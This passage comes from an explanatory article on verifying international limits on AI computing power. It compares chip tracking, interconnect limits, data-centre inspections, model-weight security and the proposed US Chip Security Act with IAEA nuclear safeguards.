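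Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical. Training a large model across many machines requires much more communication between them than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors would then check cables and ports instead of reconstructing calculations, and seals could show whether anyone had added a faster connection. This is the closest equivalent to containment in any of the proposals, though better methods of training over slow links would weaken it.

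### Hidden chips and copied models

Plutonium and uranium emit radiation that identifies them, whereas a chip emits nothing useful when switched off and gives off heat like any other computer when running. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They think hidden computing power will be the first problem to become unmanageable as less of it is needed for a violation.

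According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI located the facilities that hold 15% of them and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The rest belong to owners in China, smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors would therefore start with a much less complete inventory than they have for declared nuclear material.

New chips should be easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, before anyone could hide it.

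The amount that matters is also less stable than in nuclear safeguards. A significant quantity of plutonium is fixed, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year. After three years, the equivalent of their 16-chip limit would be

16 / 3³ ≈ 0.6 chips

They therefore want to restrict research into more efficient methods too, which goes well beyond anything that seals or cameras could verify.

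A trained model is harder still to contain. It consists of numbers called weights, stored in an ordinary computer file. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 13 minutes. The original stays in place, so a later inventory would find nothing missing. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep the weights inside a monitored data centre. This security would have to prevent copying, whereas a safeguards seal only has to reveal that someone has opened a container.

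### What exists and what the law requires

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secret keys in chips | In commercial use | Attackers with physical access |
| Location checks by signal delay | Basic prototype on the H100; Nvidia is developing its own version | Chips in transit, stolen keys |
| Fingerprints of individual chips | Tested on 24 GPUs | Speed, scale and ageing |
| Tamper-detecting enclosures for AI chips | In development | Repairs |
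| Recording of all network traffic | Research proposal | Undeclared chips |
| Secure processors that check each chip's work | Proposed; design and testing might take less than two years | Trust in whoever makes them |

Tamper-evident cameras also exist, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's models are not commercially available. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending the checks built into today's chips to a whole data centre. Tamper-evident cameras would cover the building, and outside parties could access them.

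The nearest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the United States Congress. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, it would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion. In mid-November, negotiators were still considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

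The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the government up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, says in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would meet this requirement, but objects that owners could move chips before a predictable visit. The objection is fair, since the IAEA makes some visits unannounced for the same reason.

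Industry's view of the technology is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

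Even if the bill passed, it would cover only exports. An international agreement would also have to cover chips in the United States, and foreign inspectors would have to check them.

### Would states accept inspections?

Baker argues that states have already accepted comparable intrusions. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less.

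That estimate assumes that chips have built-in verification mechanisms. Without them, the draft agreement relies on people. Keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes

3 × 365 = 1,095 person-days a year

or about 22 times the 50 person-days that safeguards rules allow for routine inspection of a reactor. The IAEA does keep inspectors permanently at some plutonium plants, so this is possible, but not at every small data centre.

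Confidentiality is also harder to protect than in most nuclear plants. A data centre may hold customers' records, military programs and models worth billions of dollars, and a leaked file cannot be recovered. Under the draft, inspectors could not remove data, and the most sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But the automated checks are the least developed part of the system, so the states most reluctant to admit inspectors would depend on technology that is not ready. Scher and colleagues write that current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring.

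Trust in the equipment is another difficulty. The IAEA designs its own cameras and seals, and can keep control of the critical parts even of joint-use equipment. But most AI chips come from one American company. Chinese inspectors might doubt what an American chip reports about itself, and a Chinese operator might suspect a hidden function in it. The draft also allows for mechanisms that could disable chips remotely. A host has much less to fear from a nuclear seal, which cannot switch off a reactor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification tools could be used for harm and that research on them could help evaders. Independent devices outside the chips, such as power meters and cameras, would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer.

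Development time may be the strongest practical objection. The IAEA's current cameras took more than five years to reach the field. Based on a 2024 estimate, Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that can withstand a state cheating in secret to take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They are optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

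AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a monitor designed for one model could be obsolete by the time it passed its tests. Equipment that does not depend on the chip's design, such as seals for crates, cameras for repair areas and meters for power and network cables, would largely avoid this problem. Governments could begin testing this equipment in a few data centres now, as Baker's proposal for an initial, incomplete system implies, but mechanisms inside the chips would have to come later.
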